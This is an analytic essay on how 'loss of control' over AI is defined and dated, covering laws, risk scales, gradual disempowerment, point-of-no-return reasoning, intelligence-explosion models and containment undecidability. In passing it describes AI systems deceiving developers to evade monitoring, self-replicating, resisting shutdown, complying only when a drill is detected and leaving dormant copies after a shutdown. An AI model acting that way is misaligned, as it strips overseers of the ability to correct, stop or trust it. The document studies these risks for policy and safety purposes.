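The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from international meetings of AI scientists, used almost the same "no clear path" wording in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also covers control that people passively give up. It says that loss of control could happen gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also calls for research to define clear, practical red lines, which suggests that its contributors thought none existed yet.

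### Legal definitions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks they should assess and reduce. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Possible sources of that risk listed in the Code include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Because the definition joins the three abilities with "or", losing any one of them is enough. A model that always shuts down when told to but fails to follow one instruction in twenty might qualify, depending on what "reliably" requires. That failure rate could be tolerable in a recipe assistant but disastrous in an agent that manages a database.

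The Code doesn't require the loss to be permanent, and neither do some older uses of the phrase. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in road safety, that a car turns away from its driver's intended path. A pilot who recovers from a spin at 2,000 feet has still lost control for a while. Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's approach, an equivalent AI incident would count as loss of control only if recovery had been extremely costly.

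California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define "loss of control." If a system escaped in March but nobody was hurt until September, this provision would not apply until September. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, under certain conditions, so officials might learn of the problem earlier.

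The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control much more broadly. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing different goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that gives a three-paragraph answer when its user asked for two sentences has caused a loss of control. The last item covers systems that "otherwise" behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might take "otherwise" to mean that the other six kinds of behaviour must be harmful too, which would exclude the chatbot's long answer. This narrower reading would avoid absurd results, although the grammar supports the literal one.

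The US Senate bill S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. According to the text on congress.wiki, the tests would help Congress judge whether controlled AI systems could "exceed human oversight or operational control". The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to machines that humans cannot control, but the bill defines superintelligence by what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has lost control of it. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it can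 "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system is also superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first test as exceeding human ability and doesn't mention matching it. If matching is enough, the ban covers systems that only equal human performance, and officials need to choose the tasks and the standard. The disempowerment test is harder to apply, because a system could conclusively demonstrate that ability only by disempowering humanity.

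The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The article argues that this would outlaw current frontier models, because the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. That is a fair reading, though a court could decide that "automate" means automating the whole process, not just some steps. The sponsors may not mind outlawing current models, because a precursor rule is supposed to apply early. But knowing when a system first showed a precursor would tell us almost nothing about whether or when people lost control.

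| Definition | What triggers it | Must the loss be irreversible? | When could a judge first apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Not strictly, but there must be no clear path back | When people have looked for a way back and found none |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No; extremely costly recovery is enough | When someone can estimate the cost of recovery |
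| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Advanced AI systems operate outside human control; the 2026 edition includes control passively given up | The 2025 wording requires that there be no clear path back | For active loss, after a failed search for a way back; for passive loss, on no obvious day |
| EU Code of Practice | A risk that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | When the risk appears, even before any loss |
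| California's SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No | After the death or injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of deviant behaviour | No | At the first deviation, if the bill becomes law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system has superintelligent abilities or a precursor trait | No loss is needed | When tests reveal the ability or trait, if the bill becomes law |

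The same chain of events could therefore give five different dates for loss of control. Suppose a developer's test finds a precursor trait in January, the model ignores an operator's rule in February, it copies itself beyond the developer's reach in April, someone is hurt in June, and officials conclude in August that recovery would be extremely expensive. Each date fits the definition in one of these texts, so a claim that AI "escaped in April" means little unless the definition is given.

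### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues responded to this disagreement by building a scale. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning passages that described in detail how an outcome came about or argued carefully for how AI could cause it. A scenario counted as loss of control if it fitted any one of the four definitions in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus, the EU Code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. This made the filter as permissive as the broadest definition, and forty scenarios passed it.

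They then kept only the twelve scenarios whose outcomes they could estimate in money. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a major war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. For half of the twelve, they found an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. They made rough estimates for the rest.

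The scale has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set in motion. The researchers used economic cost as a stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of one dollar scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points.

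The lowest degree, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, or 62 points. That limit is the inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

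The researchers acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are inexact. They found no agreed cost for an existential catastrophe, so the upper boundary is only illustrative. They note in a footnote that they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the scenarios contained too little information about persistence to estimate its cost separately. This seriously limits the scale's use for judging irreversibility. Both coordinates come from the same number, so every point lies on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. A cheap but permanent loss of control would score lower on persistence than an expensive one that engineers fixed in a week.

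The scale also gives little guidance on small incidents. The least costly of the twelve scenarios came to $30 billion, more than twenty times the upper limit for deviation, the lowest degree, so that degree has no plotted examples. At the other end of the scale, nobody would be left to apply the strict category after human extinction.

The three degrees are still useful for describing events. Calling the wiped database a deviation acknowledges that something went wrong without suggesting that AI has escaped human control. The degrees are less useful for dating events, because an incident's degree depends on how much harm it eventually causes. An incident that looks like a deviation on Monday might turn out by Friday to have been the start of a bounded loss.

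The researchers also describe a "state of vulnerability" that comes before any loss of control. In this state, AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough resources, access, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. The researchers think society will probably reach this state, because competition encourages people to give AI more access and more important work. They also think it is highly likely that a threat of a loss of control would eventually follow, since malfunctions could happen even if someone solved misalignment.

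An auditor could partly date the start of a state of vulnerability from records of permissions. A hospital, for example, can find out when it first let an AI system change drug orders without a doctor's approval. But there is no record of what a system "could" obtain by itself until it tries. A state of vulnerability is also reversible, at least at first, because people can withdraw permissions. The researchers suggest holding it in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans. If that worked, society could be vulnerable for decades without losing control.

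### Gradual disempowerment

Apollo's researchers left human disempowerment out of their scale because it was too uncertain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses on this outcome and argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an order.

The argument is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and those that keep using people for sentimental reasons will tend to lose out to competitors. People then lose their bargaining power, since a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. People can normally use one institution to correct another,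 for example by voting for a government that regulates companies. But companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, so the economy, the state and culture might all drift away from people's interests together. At the end of this process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote.

The disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people have a smaller share of influence but may be richer and healthier than before, so they might reasonably regard the change as progress. If it is absolute, they can no longer secure what they need.

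Barrett and colleagues, who apply methods from safety engineering to AI, explain that checking individual systems might not reveal the problem, because the systems could be hazardous together even if each one works exactly as its developers trained it to. They also distinguish decisive loss of control, which is quick and overt, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until a trigger causes control to be lost. Accumulative loss can be dated to the day of its trigger, although most of its causes arise much earlier, but disempowerment that continues without a trigger can't be dated this way.

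Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to the paper that he doubted AI would leave people powerless if developers can make individual AI systems do what their designers intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI systems to warn them if they were losing power, to manage their investments and to represent their interests. On this view, the real dangers are AI that doesn't follow its users' intentions and people who use AI to seize power.

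This objection works best for people who own capital or have an AI system of their own that they trust. It works less well for someone whose only bargaining power was her labour. An honest adviser can tell her that she is losing influence, but it can't make anyone need her work again. The outcome depends on how widely people share ownership, votes and access to good AI, which neither side can settle by argument alone.

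Another objection, which Chin and colleagues note leads some authors to reject the whole idea of loss of control, is that people never had this sort of control. No person or group has ever steered the world economy, and a medieval peasant had very little say in the future of Europe. This undermines the idea that humanity was once firmly in charge. But people can still lose the partial influence they have, such as the ability to vote out a government or stop buying a product.

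People can also depend on something without losing control of it. Cities depend on electricity, but few people think that power stations have disempowered them. Power stations may differ from AI in that they don't make decisions and people run them. If a city let AI run its grid, set its prices and advise the officials who regulate it, it would be harder to tell who was in charge.

The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, describes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). An observer might date the start of domination to the first order that people had to obey. Disenfranchisement would be much harder to date, because people might keep all their comforts and legal rights while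 their decisions mattered less and less.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control and recommends circuit-breakers for accidental losses, like the rules that stop trading when a market falls too fast. A stock exchange can do this because it has a price index and a fixed percentage fall at which trading stops. There is no agreed index of human influence, or agreement on how far it would have to fall. Officials could choose a threshold, such as a minimum share of government decisions that people must make, and record the day society crossed it. That date would only show when society had breached the officials' own rule.

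### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that for people who want to prevent a catastrophe, the most important date is when they can no longer reduce the risk by much. He called this the point of no return.

Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could come before AI had any dramatic effect on the world, including on economic growth. Similarly, a chess game can be lost twenty moves before checkmate, and a beginner may think it is even when a grandmaster can immediately see that it is lost. In another 2020 essay, Kokotajlo suggested that AI-powered persuasion could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer respond well to the danger. This could happen without any AI system acting on its own goals.

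His definition depends on what people working to reduce AI risk can still do. This makes it useful for deciding when to act, but different groups can have different points of no return. An independent researcher might lose all influence over a project when it becomes secret, while the company's chief executive could still cancel it. Governments might be able to intervene for longer than either. The definition also needs a standard for what counts as reducing the risk "by much". If the chance of preventing a catastrophe falls from 60 percent to 50, then to 20 and then to 5, the point of no return depends on which of these counts as too low.

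It is harder to tell that humans have lost control of AI than that a chess position is lost. Strong players can calculate that a position is lost because the rules are fixed and both sides can see the board, whereas people dealing with AI don't know all their own options, let alone those of an advanced system. Mistakenly announcing that it is too late could also do harm, because people might stop trying and miss a chance they still had.

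### Proving that control cannot be regained

To say that recovery is impossible is to say that every available method would fail. One success would refute this, but no number of failures can prove it. Failures do make it more likely. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone tries, that some way to regain control exists. If it does exist, let *q* be the chance that each independent attempt succeeds. After *n* failures, the probability that control is still recoverable is

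*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*].

If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 30 percent, five failures reduce this probability to about 14 percent and ten reduce it to about 3 percent. A judge would have to decide what probability is low enough. Real failures are less informative than the formula implies, because they often have a common cause. Ten failed attempts to cut off a system through the same cloud provider may provide little more evidence than one.

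The attempts also leave the date uncertain. Suppose engineers stop a system in a drill on 1 March, fail to stop it on 1 June, and fail nine more times by 20 June. A cautious judge might rule on 20 June that people have lost control, but they lost the ability to stop the system by that method sometime between 1 March and 1 June. More frequent drills would narrow the interval. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would require leading AI companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Regular tests of that capacity would give investigators better dates, unless a model complied only because it detected the drill.

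Even after an apparently successful recovery, people might not have regained control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and return once people relaxed their restrictions. If people shut down the known copies in July and a hidden one became active in October, they would have believed for three months that they had regained control, and the records from July would have been consistent with that belief.

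Some attempts are too destructive to make just to see whether they work. The same paper's most drastic response to a hostile AI includes shutting down power and production infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid an even worse outcome. No government would do that to find out whether its other options had run out. A government would have to rely on a model of what would happen.

In the simplest such model, a system will be beyond recovery on day *T* unless people stop it first, and stopping it takes *D* days from the decision to act. The point of no return, the last day on which they can usefully decide to act, is then day *T* − *D*. If the system will have spread out of reach by day 30 and an international shutdown takes ten days to agree and carry out, the point of no return is day 20. If governments have prepared well enough to shut it down in two days, the point of no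 return for the same AI is day 28. The point of no return therefore depends partly on institutions. This fits the paper's argument that preparation, such as physical shutdown controls for power supplies, can turn an impossible recovery into an extremely costly one.

A ship's officer can trust the calculation because shipbuilders have measured how real ships stop, but nobody has comparable measurements for an AI system that is resisting shutdown worldwide. If experts put *T* between day 20 and day 60, the deadline for starting the ten-day shutdown is between day 10 and day 50. A government that waits for the experts to narrow that range may start too late.

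The 2026 International AI Safety Report's wording makes loss of control somewhat easier to judge, because "extremely costly" doesn't require proof that every method of regaining control would fail. Before an emergency, officials can estimate what it would cost to shut down data centres or a national power grid. They would still have to show that no cheaper method would work, and an engineer could find one soon afterwards.

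## Mathematical models of accelerating AI progress

A deadline such as *T* − *D* is only as reliable as the estimate of *T*. Some models of AI progress give an exact date when AI capability becomes infinite, but people may lose control at a different time. The same equation can give a date next year or no date at all, depending on one number that researchers know only roughly.

### How growth can reach infinity

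Let *A* be the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale, and suppose it grows at the rate

growth of *A* per month = *c* · *A*^(1+*ε*),

where *c* and *ε* are constants. Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* · *A*^*ε*. If *ε* is zero, this is just *c*, so every doubling takes equally long. That is exponential growth, and *A* is finite on every date, however distant.

If *ε* is positive, the proportional rate rises as *A* rises. Each doubling of *A* raises it by a factor of 2^*ε*, so the next doubling takes less time. With *ε* = 1 and a first doubling of one year, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on. However many of these we add up, the total stays below two years, so *A* passes every finite level before the two years are over. In general, if the first doubling takes a time *d* and each later one takes *q* = 1/2^*ε* times as long as the one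 before, all of them together take

*d* + *dq* + *dq*² + … = *d* / (1 − *q*).

This is a finite-time singularity, meaning the solution becomes infinite at a definite date. If *ε* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no such date.

Calculus gives the date directly. When *ε* is positive, the quantity 1/*A*^*ε* falls in a straight line, and *A* becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. If *g* is the proportional growth rate at the start, this happens at *T*\* = 1/(*εg*), and until then

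*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*\*)^(1/*ε*).

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the infinity as a sign that some factor the model omits must become dominant before *T*\*. The model might still describe much of the growth before then well, just as an exponential describes the early growth of bacteria that will later run out of food.

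### The returns ratio

Most of the argument is therefore about *ε*. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its equation from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises that paper's reasoning: only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but companies can run many copies of AI systems that do research in parallel, and better systems would build better successors.

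Doubling software quality *A* has two opposing effects in this loop. It doubles the effective AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes good ideas harder to find, which slows proportional growth by a factor of 2^β. The net effect is to multiply the proportional growth rate by 2^ε, where *ε* = λ − β. The returns ratio is *r* = λ/β. Growth ends in a singularity if *r* is above 1, is exponential if *r* equals 1, and is slower than exponential if *r* is below 1.

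The working paper's central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *ε* is 0.39 and *r* is about 1.39. *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article by 董, reports that the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, but the latest figure GovAI cites, from Anthropic, is 26 percent.

The threshold is closer than the central value suggests. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. An estimate made under that restriction might also have a lower β, so this calculation does not refute the central value.

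Li and colleagues cite one estimate of *r* with a 90 percent credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. If β is 1.01 and capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, *A* becomes infinite after about six months when *r* is at the top of that interval. When *r* is at the bottom, each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the one before, and *A* never becomes infinite.

Li and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale to this interval, which gave a 74 percent chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain in this case. Because *T*\* is 1/(*εg*), halving *ε* doubles the wait, and values of *ε* very close to zero produce waits long enough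 to make the average infinite. Anyone who quotes an "expected date" from such a model should therefore say whether it is a median. These probabilities depend on the curve and the interval, and Li and colleagues do not vouch for either.

Feedback through the economy could also speed up AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

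### Before and after AI takes over

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* gives separate dates for a weak singularity, when machines overtake people, and a strong singularity, when AI capability becomes infinite. In the model, people do the engineering at first, so AI capability grows exponentially. Once AI matches its human engineers, it takes over their work, and growth follows the equation above with *ε* = 1.

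For illustration, the paper measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. In this model, AI catches up after about ten years and becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. If people start 1,000 times ahead instead, both dates come only five years later.

The larger problem, as the paper acknowledges, is that growth before the takeover cannot show which equation will apply afterwards. With a suitable constant, any assumed relationship between the engineer's intelligence and the pace of progress will match today's growth. A logarithmic relationship, for example, leads to extremely fast growth but never to infinity. The paper suggests that observers may still have something to measure, because the switch may be gradual. If AI speeds up its own development before it fully matches people, growth will start to bend above a straight line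 on a logarithmic chart.

### A date with a distribution

Progress also comes in steps, and their timing is partly luck. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits. Each multiplies *A* by the same factor, and the average wait shortens as *A* rises. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good. They prove that this randomness changes when the singularity happens but not whether it does, since the threshold is still *r* = 1.

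Li and colleagues illustrate the model with *ε* = 0.39 and an initial growth rate that would double *A* every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. In the smooth equation, *A* becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The formula *d*/(1 − *q*), with *d* = 4.5 months, gives 19 months because it assumes that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. In the smooth equation, growth speeds up during that doubling, so it takes only 3.94 months. Another reading of "doubling time" gives 11.54 months, so the ambiguity of the term can move the date by more than seven months. Li and colleagues stress that none of these figures is a forecast.

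The date of the singularity varies more when each improvement is larger. If each one adds 1 percent to capability, the singularity arrives after 16.7 months on average, and nine times in ten it falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the same range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. With tenfold improvements, the range is from under 7 months to 57 months. The range widens because hundreds of short waits for small improvements tend to average out, while one unusually long wait for a big breakthrough can delay the singularity.

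As the date approaches, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks in days but stays just as large relative to the time left, even for someone who knows every parameter. When progress is counted in doublings, the average time left is always 4.22 times the current expected wait for the next doubling, and nine times in ten the actual time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. This holds whether the current wait is four months or four days.

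This affects the point of no return, *T* − *D*. Suppose a response takes twelve months and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the singularity. Li and colleagues calculate that it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Their example begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response started on the first day has only an 86 percent chance of being ready in time.

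### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell which kind of growth is happening. The observer records the waits between improvements and judges whether the average wait is constant, which means exponential growth, or gets shorter by a known factor after every improvement. Seth was right to distrust the steepness of a chart, but these waits do differ between the two cases.

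Let ℓ be the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up arrivals. If an improvement multiplies capability by 1 + *h*, then ℓ = *ε* · ln(1 + *h*). After *k* improvements, the two explanations differ by *k*ℓ on a logarithmic scale, and for small differences the next wait provides evidence in proportion to (*k*ℓ)². The sum 1² + 2² + … + *n*² is roughly *n*³/3, so the total evidence grows as ℓ²*n*³. The observer needs a fixed amount of evidence for a given error rate, which makes *n* proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3). For a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, this cube-root law is

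*n* ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3).

If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.27, and the law gives *n* ≈ 7.6. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives nine. The two differ because the law is accurate only when ℓ is small. Each average wait is 0.763 times the one before, so after nine improvements the expected time left is 0.763⁹ of the original total, or about 9 percent. If each improvement adds 1 percent, ℓ is 0.00388 and the law gives *n* ≈ 129, while the exact answer is 130. After 130 improvements, about 60 percent of the expected time is left.

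| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed, by the cube-root law | Improvements needed, exactly | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 129.2 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 1.1 | 28.6 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days | 1% |

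The table assumes that the observer detects every improvement, but 1 percent improvements are the hardest to pick out from noisy test results. The table may therefore look too encouraging to anyone who thinks AI progress consists of many small steps.

The observer also has the advantage of knowing the starting rate of improvement, exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and that it would have begun with the first recorded wait. They also make only one decision, at the end. Repeating the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms and require a stricter rule. An observer who didn't know the starting rate would need roughly 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. For doublings, that would mean about fourteen, by which time only about two weeks would be left. If nobody sets a minimum for the acceleration, no fixed number of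 observations is enough, because the true acceleration could always be too slight to detect.

Real observers also have to decide what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. It had sorted the 722 into 372 families of related results, so a person counting ideas that week could have defended several totals. Because all 722 came out on the same day, an observer could learn little from the release date about when the model produced each result.

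### Why a delay removes the infinity

A new AI system can't help with research until somebody has trained and deployed it. Suppose this always takes three months. During the first three months, only existing systems can contribute, so progress is finite. During the next three, only systems from the first period or earlier can contribute, so progress is finite again. The same is true of every later period. Since only finitely many three-month periods fit before any given date, total progress by that date is also finite.

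Li and colleagues prove that in such a model any fixed delay, however short, rules out a singularity for every value of *r*. The random version has no singularity either. The proof assumes all the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not cover a system that could also improve itself instantly.

Ord reaches the same conclusion using the generation time, his term for how long one round of the feedback loop takes. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total grows without limit, so no singularity can occur however much AI improves in each round. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, the total is two years, and even a small fixed gain per round is enough to produce a singularity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink all the way to zero, so he expects growth that is faster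 than exponential but has no singularity to be the normal case.

Growth can still be very fast without reaching infinity. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, capability at 1,000 times its starting level would reach a million times the starting level 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months. Ord adds that progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

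So in this model too, AI would never meet the strong definition of a singularity, however fast it advanced. With some measures of capability, however, AI could meet it too easily. The 2020 paper says that if the strong singularity has happened, every weaker kind has happened too. But suppose we measure capability by the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes. This number becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes, so a perfect pocket calculator would meet the strong definition without exceeding human intelligence in general. Ord uses a similar example to show that some infinities come from the choice of measure.

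Li and colleagues give another example, in which oversight falls behind capability even though growth never accelerates. A growing share of the AI workforce moves from capability research to oversight research, which slows capability to ordinary exponential growth. However, oversight research gets harder so quickly that oversight grows at only half the exponential rate of capability. The ratio of oversight to capability therefore falls towards zero, even as the share of the workforce on oversight approaches 100 percent. An observer who watched only for acceleration would see nothing unusual. Nobody has a real measure of oversight to put into these equations, though, and Li and colleagues warn that the ratio may be a poor guide to whether oversight is adequate.

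### A rolling test for faster-than-exponential growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test for faster-than-exponential growth that uses data companies could collect. At regular intervals, an analyst records the capability *I* and how fast it is growing, then plots the logarithm of that speed against the logarithm of *I* over a recent window of time. The slope of the best-fitting line, *p*, corresponds to 1 + *ε*. Exponential growth has a slope of 1, and faster growth has a higher slope. The analyst repeats the calculation as the window moves forward, and raises an alarm if *p* is still above 1 after subtracting a margin for error.

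The paper treats a sustained alarm as evidence of a coming singularity only if growth isn't running into limits on power, memory or data transfer. If *p* stays at or below 1 and measurements confirm that those limits hold growth back enough, the test would certify that no singularity is coming. The paper does not run the test on real data.

By their formula, the test may need more data than there is time to collect. Suppose the true slope is 1.39, and the analyst accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the acceleration. If the noise in the measured speeds is as large as the spread of capability within the window, both on a logarithmic scale, the test needs about 41 independent measurements. At one a month, that takes nearly three and a half years, but in Li and colleagues' illustration capability becomes infinite in less than a year and a half.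 Weekly measurements would be quicker, though four measurements of the same model in one month are hardly independent.

The choice of scale is a more basic problem. Suppose a capability score goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The gains double whenever the score doubles, so *p* is 1. If someone adds 100 to every score, the gains are the same, but now they double when the score rises by about 1 percent, from 101 to 102. The slope jumps to about 70 and sets off the alarm, although the AI hasn't changed. Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero on a chosen reference date, so choosing a different date could change whether the alarm goes off. Rescaling the individual scores also changes the slope, although they claim it doesn't. If capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so switching to the logarithm lowers *p* from 1 to 0.

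Ord shows that the threshold for a true singularity is more robust, because switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't affect whether it becomes infinite. However, no finite stretch of data can show whether that will happen. If the monthly growth rate starts at 10 percent and rises by ten percentage points each month, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Slow growth now could also precede an explosion later. Ord would count a slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and he suggests that companies also report their generation times. If those times were falling, that would at least show that the loop is speeding up in the way a singularity requires.

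### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. Li and colleagues recount that the curve was the growth equation with *ε* = 1 and that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. On such a curve, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so from late 1960 the next doubling should have taken 33 years and the one after that about 16. The curve predicted about 200 billion people a year before the date, 66 times as many as in 1960, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

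According to the 2020 singularity paper, population followed this kind of curve until about 1970, so nothing in two millennia of data showed that the pattern would end within about ten years. The equation assumed that more people would always mean proportionally faster growth, but people began to have fewer children. A model of AI progress with a constant *ε* makes the same kind of assumption about research, with far fewer years of data to support it.

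Extrapolation can also wrongly predict a slowdown. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted a sum of S-shaped curves to the number of famous AI systems since 1950. It concluded that the current wave was progressing fastest around 2024 and would fade by 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. AI has since taken over a growing part of AI research, which makes 2024 look like a poor choice for the peak. Counting famous systems also reveals little about what each can do. More importantly, this method could never have predicted a singularity, because every S-curve has a ceiling. Von Foerster's prediction of a singularity was likewise built into his choice of curve.

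### What no program can decide

Observers might examine an AI system's code to work out what it will do, instead of extrapolating from growth. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can do this for every possible program. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

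Suppose we had a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and determine whether running it would ever harm people. We could take any harmless program that might never stop and add a harmful instruction at the end. The combined program would cause harm only if the original program stopped, so we could use the checker to determine whether the original stops. Turing proved that no program can do that in every case. A perfect harm checker therefore can't exist, and neither can a containment method that depends on one.

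Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. By a related theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Exceeding human intelligence is such a property, if someone can define it precisely, so there can be no universal detector even for the weak singularity.

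These results are about checking every possible program, including ones written to defeat the checker, so they don't rule out checking a particular one. A program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check, and engineers can prove useful facts about much larger programs if they design them with proof in mind. A checker could also answer "don't know" for some programs, and a cautious operator could refuse to run those. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, but it would block some harmless systems, perhaps including every large neural network in use today.

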